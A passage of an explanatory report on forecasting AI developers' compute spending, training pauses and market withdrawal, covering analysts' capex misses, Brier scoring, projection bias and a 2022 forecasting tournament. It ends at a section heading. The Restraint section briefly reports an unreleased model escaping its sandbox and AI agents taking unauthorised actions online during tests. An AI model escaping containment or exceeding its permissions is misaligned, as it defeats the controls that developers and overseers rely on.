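# Forecasting AI developers' compute spending, restraint and withdrawal from markets

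## What is forecast, by whom, and what projection means

Forecasts of AI developers' conduct are estimates of what the companies that build the most capable AI models will do. Most concern how much these companies will spend on computing power, whether they will hold work back, or whether they will leave a market. Investors use the forecasts to value shares, suppliers use them to decide how many chips and power plants to build, and governments use them to judge whether companies will slow down without a law requiring it.

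A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. These developers get much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The two groups overlap because Alphabet and Meta also train their own large models.

### Spending

The most visible measure is capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Listed companies report it every quarter and also publish guidance, meaning how much they expect to spend. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

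Even a reported figure depends on what is counted. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the same companies and quarter. Nearly all of the difference between this total and Fitzgerald's is in the figure for Amazon, which is $75.8 billion in the article and $78.7 billion in Fitzgerald's count, which includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases). A forecast of $77 billion for Amazon would have been too high by the first measure and too low by the second.

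Contracted compute is computing capacity that a company has agreed to buy or rent later. At the end of September, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which also cover inventory and energy. Anthropic redacted its total from the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) gives two outside figures. Reuters, working from an earlier confidential prospectus, reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. MarketWatch arrived at up to $807 billion by adding potential spending to firm commitments. Because the two totals count different things, forecasters can't infer growth from the difference between them.

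The narrowest measure is the largest single training run, measured by its cost or by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. This measure bears most directly on what a model can do, but outsiders know the least about it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use combined. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing power among these three uses, so nobody can work out the cost of a single run from those accounts.

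Of the three kinds of conduct, spending is still the easiest to forecast and to check. Four companies reporting quarterly produce sixteen results a year, and forecasters can measure the size of any miss. A miss does not necessarily mean that a company has changed its plans, though. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, against its own forecast of $50 billion and analysts' average estimate of $50.7 billion, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). The company blamed outside suppliers for delivering cloud capacity late and said its overall spending plan had not changed.

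### Restraint

A developer shows restraint when it could go ahead but chooses to pause training, delay a release or limit access to a model. Observing a pause requires a training run that stopped or a start date that moved. Observing a delayed release requires a model that was ready and an intended release date that passed. Access is limited when some customers receive a model but others who would ordinarily have received it do not.

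*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for tests. Anthropic then halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributed that halt to AI agents taking unauthorised action on the internet during tests. But accidents may not be the only cause of pauses that forecasters need to consider. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100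 staff to safety* (Mathur) reported that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company said no incident had caused it.

The condition that the developer "could have gone ahead" excludes some cases that look like restraint. InternetUA's *Після обмежень Anthropic. Компанії закликали владу США чітко визначити правила* (2026), relaying Politico, reported in June that the US government had in effect suspended the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That case is excluded because the government made the decision. OpenAI's case is less clear, because it was opening GPT-5.6 to a limited group of users while it negotiated launch procedures with the administration.

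Restraint is also partly hidden. A critical blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. In its October share filing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. The blogger accepts that something moved, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. That seems right. The filing makes a delay credible, but the dates still rest on the company's word. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and Anthropic may extend the delay if its security work falls short.

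Each developer's choice also depends on its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. In that model, nobody slows down alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew a similar conclusion from the October filing, writing that apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would "pace the frontier" only if the whole industry did. A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described "voluntary and unilateral" steps by Anthropic, which he runs. Whether those steps contradict thezvi depends on how long a delay must last to count as pacing.

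### Withdrawal

Withdrawal means that a developer removes a product from a country or a customer group, or gives up building frontier models. The evidence is a date after which people who had access no longer have it. A late launch in a country counts as restraint, because nobody there had access to lose. A government ban on a product does not count as withdrawal by the developer. Exit from frontier development is the hardest form of withdrawal to assign a date to, because a company can keep selling its old models for years after it stops training new ones.

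Companies often threaten withdrawal as a bargaining move. A developer that announces it will leave if a bill passes usually wants a different bill. If legislators give in, the developer stays, and observers cannot tell whether it would have left. If they hold firm, the developer must either leave and lose customers or stay and lose credibility. Instead of treating the threat as a plan, a forecaster should therefore multiply the probability that the bill passes by the probability that the company leaves if it does.

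Some statements about exit depend on conditions that outsiders cannot check, such as a company's own beliefs. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable but adds, on safe AI, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

### Who forecasts, and what an error costs them

Financial analysts at banks and research firms forecast capex, and data companies combine their figures into a consensus estimate, which is the average or median. Clients lose money when the estimate is wrong. After Microsoft's low September figure, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity to customers including Microsoft, fell about 5% in late trading. Analysts have a reason to stay near the consensus, because being wrong alone is riskier for them than being wrong along with everyone else.

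Banks have a further interest in high forecasts because they sell the financing for construction. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that hyperscaler capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, and a Goldman Sachs forecast of another $400 billion of borrowing that year. The cover of Anthropic's filing also lists Goldman Sachs among the banks handling the share sale. This interest is not evidence that the banks' numbers are too high.

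On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, volunteers post probabilities and compete for points and standing. On betting markets, people stake money. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Both reward people for predicting how the organisers will settle the question, which may differ from what the company actually does.

Research institutes depend on a reputation for accuracy, but some also campaign. The AI Futures Project, for example, publishes forecasts of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, by one of its forecasters (Lifland, 2026), argued that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A prediction that companies will not restrain themselves supports the case for forcing them to. The prediction may still be correct, but only a record of past forecasts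 scored against outcomes can show how far to trust the forecaster.

Government analysts estimate what foreign developers and states will do. Their estimates are often secret, so outsiders can rarely check how accurate they were. Missing a rival's advance is probably worse for an official than overstating it, which would push estimates upward.

The developers know the most about their own plans and partly control the outcome, but they also have reasons to slant what they say. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) suggested that public caution could win the companies political influence and appeal to investors before a stock listing. But Anthropic warned in its filing that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the November announcement,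 but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

### Stating and scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event. An example question, about an invented developer called Northgate, is "Will Northgate stop training its largest model for at least 14 consecutive days between 1 January and 31 March?"

A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose the records cover five developers for eight quarters each, and four of these 40 cases contained a pause of that length. A forecaster called Ana states the base rate, 10%. Ben notices that Northgate has just had a security breach. Five of the 40 cases followed a breach, and two of those five contained a pause, so he states 40%. Ben's cases are more like Northgate's situation, but he has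 only five of them.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Northgate pauses, Ana scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores 0.36. If it does not, Ana scores 0.01 and Ben scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

Under this rule, forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such questions is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. With a true chance of 10%, Ana would average 0.09 and Ben 0.18. Nobody can tell from a single quarter which of them had the better number, so a proper test needs many questions.

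They also need resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. For example, Hindustan Times described Anthropic's delay as a pause in training, but pre-training of the new model had not begun, so no run stopped. The answer to the Northgate question, as worded, would therefore be no. If the question had asked about "delaying a planned training run", the answer would be yes, provided that the company's own statement counts as proof under the rules.

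### Projection and the errors that resemble it

Projection means predicting what others will do based on one's own beliefs, motives or limits. Intelligence analysts call it mirror imaging when they do this with a foreign government or rival.

Suppose an analyst works at a small data-centre company that wanted to build but was refused bank loans. Asked how much a much larger rival will spend next year, she forecasts $60 billion, assuming the rival cannot borrow either. The rival borrows easily and spends $90 billion. She based her assumption on her own firm's trouble with lenders when she could have looked up the rival's credit. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

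Other errors could have produced the same $60 billion estimate, and we can't tell which from the number alone. She might have anchored on the rival's published spending of $55 billion last year and adjusted too little. She might have reacted too little to news, raising her estimate from $57 billion to $60 billion after a huge bond sale that justified a much larger increase. Or she might have been thinking wishfully, because a rival that builds less leaves more customers for her firm.

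One can distinguish projection from anchoring, underreaction and wishful forecasting by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. An analyst was projecting if she would have forecast a higher number for a rival had her own firm got its loan, given the same information about the rival and the same stake in the result. An anchored forecast shifts when the starting figure changes. Underreaction shows up across a series of revisions that are each in the right direction but too small. A wishful forecast shifts when the forecaster stands to gain from the opposite outcome.

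Real forecasts seldom allow such a clear comparison. The analysts who expected $50.7 billion from Microsoft were close to the company's own forecast of $50 billion, which was also wrong. They may have anchored on the company's figure or reasonably trusted the people who sign the contracts, but nothing here suggests projection.

Reasoning from oneself is sometimes sound. If the banks had refused the analyst's firm because credit was becoming scarce for everyone who builds data centres, the refusal would be real evidence about the rival. It would be weak evidence if they refused because her firm was small and already in debt. Projection becomes an error when the forecaster gives her own case more weight than the similarity between the two companies justifies. Experiments on how people predict others have tried to measure that excess weight.

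## Financial analysts' estimates of capital spending against actual spending

Analysts' full-year estimates of hyperscalers' capital spending were far too low from 2024 to 2026. In the September quarter of 2026, their estimates were too high for three of the four largest spenders.

### How an analyst builds an estimate

Most estimates start from company guidance. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors to expect capital spending of $195–205 billion for the year. It had spent $131.95 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, which left $63–73 billion for the last quarter. To reach that range, Alphabet would have to spend 23% to 42% more than the record $51.4 billion it spent in the September quarter. An analyst who estimates $68 billion, the midpoint, needs evidence besides the guidance that Alphabet can increase its spending that quickly.

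Analysts check whether a company can pay for its capex by comparing it with revenue and with operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it invests. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) calculated that Alphabet's capex came to 121% of its operating cash flow in the September quarter. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. A company can keep capex above 100% of operating cash flow only while it has savings or investors willing to fund it, so analysts must now also forecast whether investors will keep doing so.

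A company's order backlog, the value of contracts that customers have signed but it has not yet fulfilled, gives an idea of how much capacity it needs. 鲍奕龙 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, put the backlog of Amazon's cloud unit, Amazon Web Services, at $578 billion. That was about three years of sales at the unit's annual rate of $184 billion. The total does not show when customers will want the capacity.

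Chip suppliers' sales provide outside evidence of a company's spending. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sold about $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in its third quarter, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on the German investors' site aktiencheck. Some analysts look further up the supply chain to TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others. A Bank of America analyst quoted in Edwards's *The $600 billion wave of AI ‘capex’ growth boosting stocks* (2026) called TSMC's own investment plan of about $54 billion for 2026 a good leading indicator, because TSMC talks to all the hyperscalers and has to commit its money first.

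Chip sales do little to help analysts forecast spending on buildings, which took about 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the September quarter. Analysts instead follow planning permits, power connections and leases, which can become public long before the construction bills do. Leases are hard to interpret, though, because the building and the spending may appear in different companies' accounts. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald was not sure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its capex. An analyst who added up the cost of all Meta's construction sites would therefore overestimate its capex.

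### The record from 2024 to 2026

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts' consensus estimates implied that hyperscalers' capital spending would grow by roughly 20% over the year. It grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

In August 2025, analysts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend $350 billion that year and $402 billion in 2026, according to *A $400 billion bonanza?* (Nguyen and Bary, 2025). Analysts at the investment bank Roth Capital Partners thought the 2026 figure was conservative. The four companies had increased their spending by $81 billion in 2024 and looked set to increase it by $115 billion in 2025, but the consensus estimate for 2026 was an increase of only about $50 billion, including $7 billion from Microsoft.

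According to Goldman Sachs, the consensus estimate for 2026 rose from $465 billion to $527 billion after the companies reported their third-quarter results that autumn. Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an undated note from the investment firm Coatue, gives a similar figure of $518 billion and puts it 65% above what analysts had expected at the start of the year. That implies a starting estimate of about $314 billion.

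In January 2026 Edwards collected new forecasts of capital spending for the year, including $539 billion from Goldman Sachs and $641 billion from Bank of America. Both banks expected growth to slow to 17% or less in 2027. Within weeks the four largest spenders had published plans totaling more than $640 billion by Fitzgerald's count, which includes his own estimate for Microsoft. By July their guidance had reached $720–745 billion. Amazon accounted for a good part of the rise. It spent $128 billion in 2025, announced in February that it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, and raised that figure to $220 billion in July, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

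Goldman Sachs pointed out in a December article that the consensus estimate had been too low two years running. Based on earlier investment booms, it argued that capital spending in 2026 could be as much as $200 billion above the consensus, or about $727 billion. Yet the bank's own forecast the following month was only 2% above the consensus, so it evidently did not fully correct for the bias it had identified.

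These totals do not all cover the same companies. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) includes Oracle and reports $330 billion in spending in the first half of 2026, with $469 billion expected in the second. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, adds four Chinese companies, for a total of $957 billion.

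| Date of figure | Companies counted | Capex in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $402 billion (consensus) | Nguyen and Bary |
| December 2025 | Hyperscalers, not named | $527 billion (consensus) | Goldman Sachs |
| January 2026 | Not named | $539 billion and $641 billion (two banks) | Edwards |
| August 2026 | The same four and Oracle | $799 billion (half spent, half estimated) | Barron's |
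| October 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion (guidance) | Fitzgerald |
| Undated | The same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | $957 billion (one firm) | Telecompaper |

The August 2025 and October 2026 figures are the fairest to compare because they cover the same four companies. Guidance for 2026 ended up about 80% above what analysts had expected in August 2025. The $720–740 billion is around 40% above Goldman Sachs's figure of $527 billion, but Goldman Sachs does not name the companies its figure covers. If they included Oracle, the real gap was wider.

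Fiscal years also cause confusion. Microsoft's runs from July to June, so its fiscal 2027 began in July 2026. UDN assigned Microsoft's latest forecast, $170 billion, to fiscal 2027 in one passage and to calendar 2027 in another. The forecast is for calendar 2026, as Microsoft's spending confirms. The company had already spent $118.1 billion between January and September, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

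Barron's found that by August 2026 analysts had raised their fiscal-2027 estimates for five companies by an average of 183% since their first forecasts, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's estimate rose 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion. The increases were 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure may be lower partly because half of its fiscal 2027 falls in 2026, when all five companies were spending less. The average also gives Oracle the same weight as Amazon, which spends far more. Even so, Barron's found that each company's revision was its largest in at least ten years.

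A revision does not yet show that the earlier estimate was wrong, because the companies have not yet spent the money. But Barron's cited a technology analyst at the research firm I/O Fund and Goldman Sachs' portfolio strategists, who both thought the 2027 estimates were still too low.

### Would a simple rule have done better?

A persistence forecast applies last year's growth rate to the coming year. It requires no knowledge of the companies, so analysts should be able to beat it. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* provides a yearly series for testing this method, rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026. Vanguard labels the 2026 figure as actual spending, but the year is not over, so it must be partly an estimate.

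Spending grew from $241 billion to $416 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.73. For 2026, the rule multiplies $416 billion by the same factor, which gives about $718 billion, 8% below Vanguard's figure. To make the analysts' forecasts comparable, the last column of the table applies the growth they expected at the start of each year to the previous year's spending. They expected growth of about 20% for 2024 and 2025, according to Goldman Sachs, and 34% for 2026, according to a Wells Fargo note that Edwards quoted.

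| Year | Vanguard's figure | Persistence forecast | Analysts' expected growth applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $241 billion | $149 billion | $185 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $377 billion | $289 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion (part estimate) | $718 billion | $557 billion |

Analysts did better than persistence in 2024. Spending had dipped from $159 billion to $154 billion in 2023, so persistence predicted another dip just as the boom began, while analysts at least expected growth to return. Persistence was much closer in 2025 and 2026, because the boom continued and analysts kept expecting it to fade.

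The rule's estimates were too high in the two years before the boom. It gave $177 billion for 2022, when the companies spent $159 billion, and $193 billion for 2023, when they spent $154 billion. The rule does well in the middle of a boom but badly at both ends, so it would be rash to conclude that analysts should switch to it. The comparison is also rough, since Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo may each have counted different companies.

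For 2027, persistence gives about $1,450 billion on Vanguard's series, whereas Vanguard plots a consensus of about $1,100 billion, followed by almost no growth up to 2030. Other forecasts have risen, with Bank of America's for 2027 going from $739 billion in January to as much as $1,163 billion after the third-quarter results. In August Nvidia's Colette Kress predicted about $1,300 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, although Nvidia sells to all of them and benefits if they believe their rivals are buying. Fitzgerald thought his four companies would probably spend a trillion dollars unless developers seriously slowed down. Few companies have said when their spending will stop growing. Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

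### Two signs of a pullback in early 2025

Twice in early 2025, investors and analysts thought they saw the spending boom ending.

In January DeepSeek, a Chinese developer working under US limits on chip exports, released a model called R1 that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, which took almost $600 billion off its market value. Many investors reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, the hyperscalers would soon buy fewer of them.

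Hyperscaler capex rose by 73% in 2025, on Vanguard's figures, despite the prediction that cheaper training would lead to cuts. That prediction relied on the cost of one final training run, which is a poor guide to total capex. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, and most hyperscaler capacity does other work, including serving customers. If models become cheaper to run, customers may also use them so much more that the total bill goes up, though the record does not show whether this happened. Nobody can convert the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares into an expected level of spending either, because investors may have feared that Nvidia would lose its high profit margins even if its customers kept building.

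In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US data-centre leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of power. In March they added that Microsoft had dropped projects totalling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe. They took this to mean that Microsoft had secured more capacity than it expected to need. Microsoft replied that it still planned to spend over $80 billion in the fiscal year ending that June.

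Microsoft was short of capacity by autumn. It spent nearly $35 billion in the September quarter of 2025, 74% more than a year earlier and above the $30.34 billion analysts had expected, according to CNA's *Microsoft's massive AI spending draws investor concerns as cloud business booms* (2025). Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, admitted that the company was behind and needed to spend. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year and nearly double its data-centre footprint within two years. It also planned to spend more on leases that year.

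TD Cowen may well have been right about the cancelled leases and wrong only about what they meant. CNA noted that Microsoft had recently let some OpenAI contracts go to Oracle, and that some analysts praised Microsoft for saving scarce capacity for more profitable customers. A company choosing between customers can drop sites in one place while building faster elsewhere. Cancelled leases are good evidence about particular sites, but forecasting total capex also requires knowing what the company is signing in their place.

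### The shortfalls of autumn 2026

In the September quarter of 2026, analysts' estimates for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were too high, so guessing higher on the basis of these earlier episodes would have increased the error. Microsoft, as already described, spent $45.2 billion when analysts expected $50.7 billion. Alphabet spent $51.36 billion against an expected $55.09 billion, according to UDN. Meta had the largest shortfall, spending $34.9 billion, 15% less than the Bloomberg consensus of $41 billion given in 金融界's *Meta周三公布第三季财报 彭博预估营收633亿美元* (2026).

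CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reported that Amazon's capital spending was $77.26 billion, about $20 billion more than analysts expected. Different ways of counting that spending give totals less than $3 billion apart, so the choice of method cannot explain the gap.

The four estimates total about $204 billion, and actual spending was about $209 billion. Analysts were therefore within 3% on the total, although they missed each company's spending by between 7% and 35% of its estimate. The forecasts were very useful for a chip maker that supplies all four companies, but almost no use to an investor in Meta. The estimates come from several data services, so the close match between the totals is only approximate.

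The late deliveries that Microsoft blamed affected contracts under which outside firms supply it with access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026). Microsoft's capex figure includes finance leases, so this rented capacity may not be counted until the supplier delivers it. Microsoft also cut its forecast for the whole of 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, a reduction close to its $4.8 billion shortfall against its own quarterly forecast. That fits a delay into 2027, since a company that wanted to spend less would probably have cut its forecast by more. Hood expects capex to accelerate between January and June 2027. If it doesn't, a cut in spending will look more likely.

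Alphabet spent less than analysts estimated. However, it kept its forecast for the year and expected capex to increase significantly in 2027, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). If it spends at least $63 billion in the last quarter, analysts will have been wrong only about timing. Amazon spent more than analysts estimated, but this also seems to have been largely a matter of timing, since it left its forecast for the year at $220 billion.

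Price changes make these figures even harder to interpret. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Shares Drop After Spending Soars, Online Business Slows* (2026) linked a shortage of memory chips to Amazon's July increase from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Hood also mentioned higher memory and storage costs. If a shortage raises chip prices, analysts can underestimate a company's spending even when they correctly predict how much computing power it will get.

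### Why the annual estimates ran low

One possible explanation is that analysts anchor on company guidance. Microsoft's quarterly figures offer some support. The company predicted about $30 billion for the September quarter of 2025, and analysts expected $30.34 billion. A year later it predicted $50 billion, and analysts expected $50.7 billion. Both times the consensus was within 2% of the company's figure, and both forecasts were too low in 2025 and too high in 2026. Two quarters at one company are not much evidence, but they fit reliance on guidance better than a habit of guessing low. They aren't enough to determine whether analysts were wrong to rely on guidance.

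For full years, guidance explains only part of the gap. In January, Goldman Sachs forecast $539 billion for 2026, before the companies had published most of their plans. Those plans totaled roughly $640 billion, and by October the companies had raised their guidance to $720–740 billion. About half of the gap between the forecast and the October guidance therefore existed before analysts had full guidance, and the rest came from companies raising their plans. This split is approximate because Goldman Sachs may have counted different companies.

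Slow revision fits the annual record well. The consensus estimate for 2026 rose from about $314 billion at the start of 2025 to $402 billion in August, $465 billion in early autumn and $527 billion in December. If analysts had made full use of the news each time, they would have had to lower their estimates about as often as they raised them. But the companies were also announcing larger plans during the year, and analysts could not be expected to foresee decisions that the companies had not yet made. The three increases also came during a single boom, so they are not independent evidence of slow revision. A statistical test would need individual analysts' estimates over many more years.

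Caution about returns may also have kept the estimates low, but this is harder to establish. Analysts at Citi, quoted by Nguyen and Bary, thought that delivering AI often cost more than customers gained from it. An analyst who believes this may expect boards to lose patience and cut spending. If such caution lowered the estimates, the analysts with the lowest forecasts of AI revenue should also have had the lowest forecasts of capex. The consensus is an average, so it can't show whether they did. Roth's analysts called the 2026 estimates conservative regardless of how or when the returns arrived, which suggests that at least some forecasters treated spending and returns as separate questions.

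The last possible explanation is projection, meaning that analysts assumed hyperscalers face the same limits as an ordinary company, which keeps its investment within the cash it earns and stops when lenders disapprove. Spending did exceed those limits. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the September quarter of 2026, meaning that they invested more than their operations brought in. An analyst who assumed that investment would stay within cash flow would have forecast too little spending.

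However, she may have expected Alphabet to keep its spending within its cash flow because of the company's own history, not because she was projecting her employer's budget or her own onto it. Until the middle of 2026, Alphabet had never reported a quarter of negative free cash flow in its 22 years as a public company. Some analysts had also rejected in advance the idea that cash flow would cap spending. In December 2025, Goldman Sachs argued that supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely to limit spending than cash flow or balance sheets.

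The published figures show that Microsoft's quarterly consensus moves with the company's guidance, and that the annual estimates were already low before most guidance arrived. They cannot distinguish caution about returns from projection, because both would produce the same low estimates. To tell them apart, researchers would need at least to see the assumptions in each analyst's model.

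## Tournaments and trend models of training compute

Analysts seldom publish the assumptions behind their capex estimates, but a 2022 forecasting tournament had its teams write theirs down. One question was about the cost of the largest single training run. The typical forecast was much too low, and the teams' written reasons help explain why.

### The tournament and its question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people can forecast better, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests, and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, and each team summarised its members' reasons. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

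Participants estimated how much the largest AI experiment would cost in compute by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, a post written jointly with the institute, gives medians for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. The groups were small, with just over 30 superforecasters and at most 19 experts, of whom no more than seven specialised in AI. The experts' estimates started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell during the team discussions, which probably took them further from the right answer. The superforecasters' estimates rose only a little.

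The superforecasters' figures imply that spending on the largest training run would grow by 6.4–11% a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' figures imply 5.7–19.5%. The research institute Epoch AI assumed 34–91% a year in a May 2023 model. Hadshar calculated each tournament range by comparing participants' low estimates for 2024 with their low estimates for 2050, and likewise for the high estimates. This leaves out anyone who thought spending might start low and end high, so the ranges probably understate participants' uncertainty. Epoch's rate also came from recent history, while the tournament rates are averages over 26 years, during which growth would have to slow at some point.

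Even so, over 26 years spending would grow 15-fold at 11% a year and about 2,000-fold at 34%. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, which would raise the cost of a training run from $35 million to only about $300 million by 2050.

A difference of this size can substantially change a larger model's forecast. Epoch's model of when AI would transform the economy gave a median date of 2036 with its default settings. When Hadshar used the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic improvements, the median moved to 2065, and with the experts' figures it moved to 2052. Spending growth was the largest single cause of the difference in dates.

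### The reasons the teams gave

Several teams thought that training costs had stopped rising. One wrote that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for a few years, noting that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same. Another pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, although the older trend implied a training run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021. The teams based this view on the evidence they had, which covered only models that developers had described in public.

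OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then. Epoch later estimated the cost at between $43 million and $50 million, so the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was probably already too low when they submitted it. The question counted unreleased models, but few forecasters seem to have allowed for an expensive one.

Another team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google. Technology shares had fallen sharply that year, and the team was describing the companies that would do the spending. The argument was weak where it inferred a company's AI budget from its total budget. A company can lay off staff and buy more chips in the same year, and may lay off staff to pay for the chips.

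In 2022, Google DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that there was too little text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-4 took about 35 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. The team had real evidence for a data bottleneck but underestimated developers' ability to get around it.

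Some forecasters argued that spending could not keep growing as fast as it had up to 2018, because the largest training run would then have cost about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's whole budget. They were right, but it doesn't follow that growth would slow to anywhere near the rate implied by the superforecasters' medians. OpenAI had measured a doubling in training compute every 3.6 months up to 2018, while the medians imply a doubling in spending every 8.4 years.

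Other teams expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to hold costs down. That would happen if developers wanted a model of fixed quality for as little money as possible, but a developer that wants the best model it can afford will spend the savings on a larger training run. The forecasters may well have based their assumption on how ordinary buyers behave, though their written reasons don't show where it came from.

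One team's remark comes closer than any of these to projecting a forecaster's own views onto companies. Some of its members did not expect much profit from more spending, and the team suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies were "about to come to their senses and stop spending so much money." Predicting a cut on that basis means assuming that executives will adopt the forecaster's view of what is sensible. But the remark began with "maybe", and the team also gave other reasons for a slowdown.

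Teams that gave higher forecasts cited competition among rich companies, AI's potential value, and the chance of a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Competition was the best guide of the three. But the low forecasts were also mostly based on facts about the industry, so projection is a poor explanation for most of the error. Old data and too much confidence that a bottleneck would hold explain more of it.

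### The forecasts against the cost of real runs

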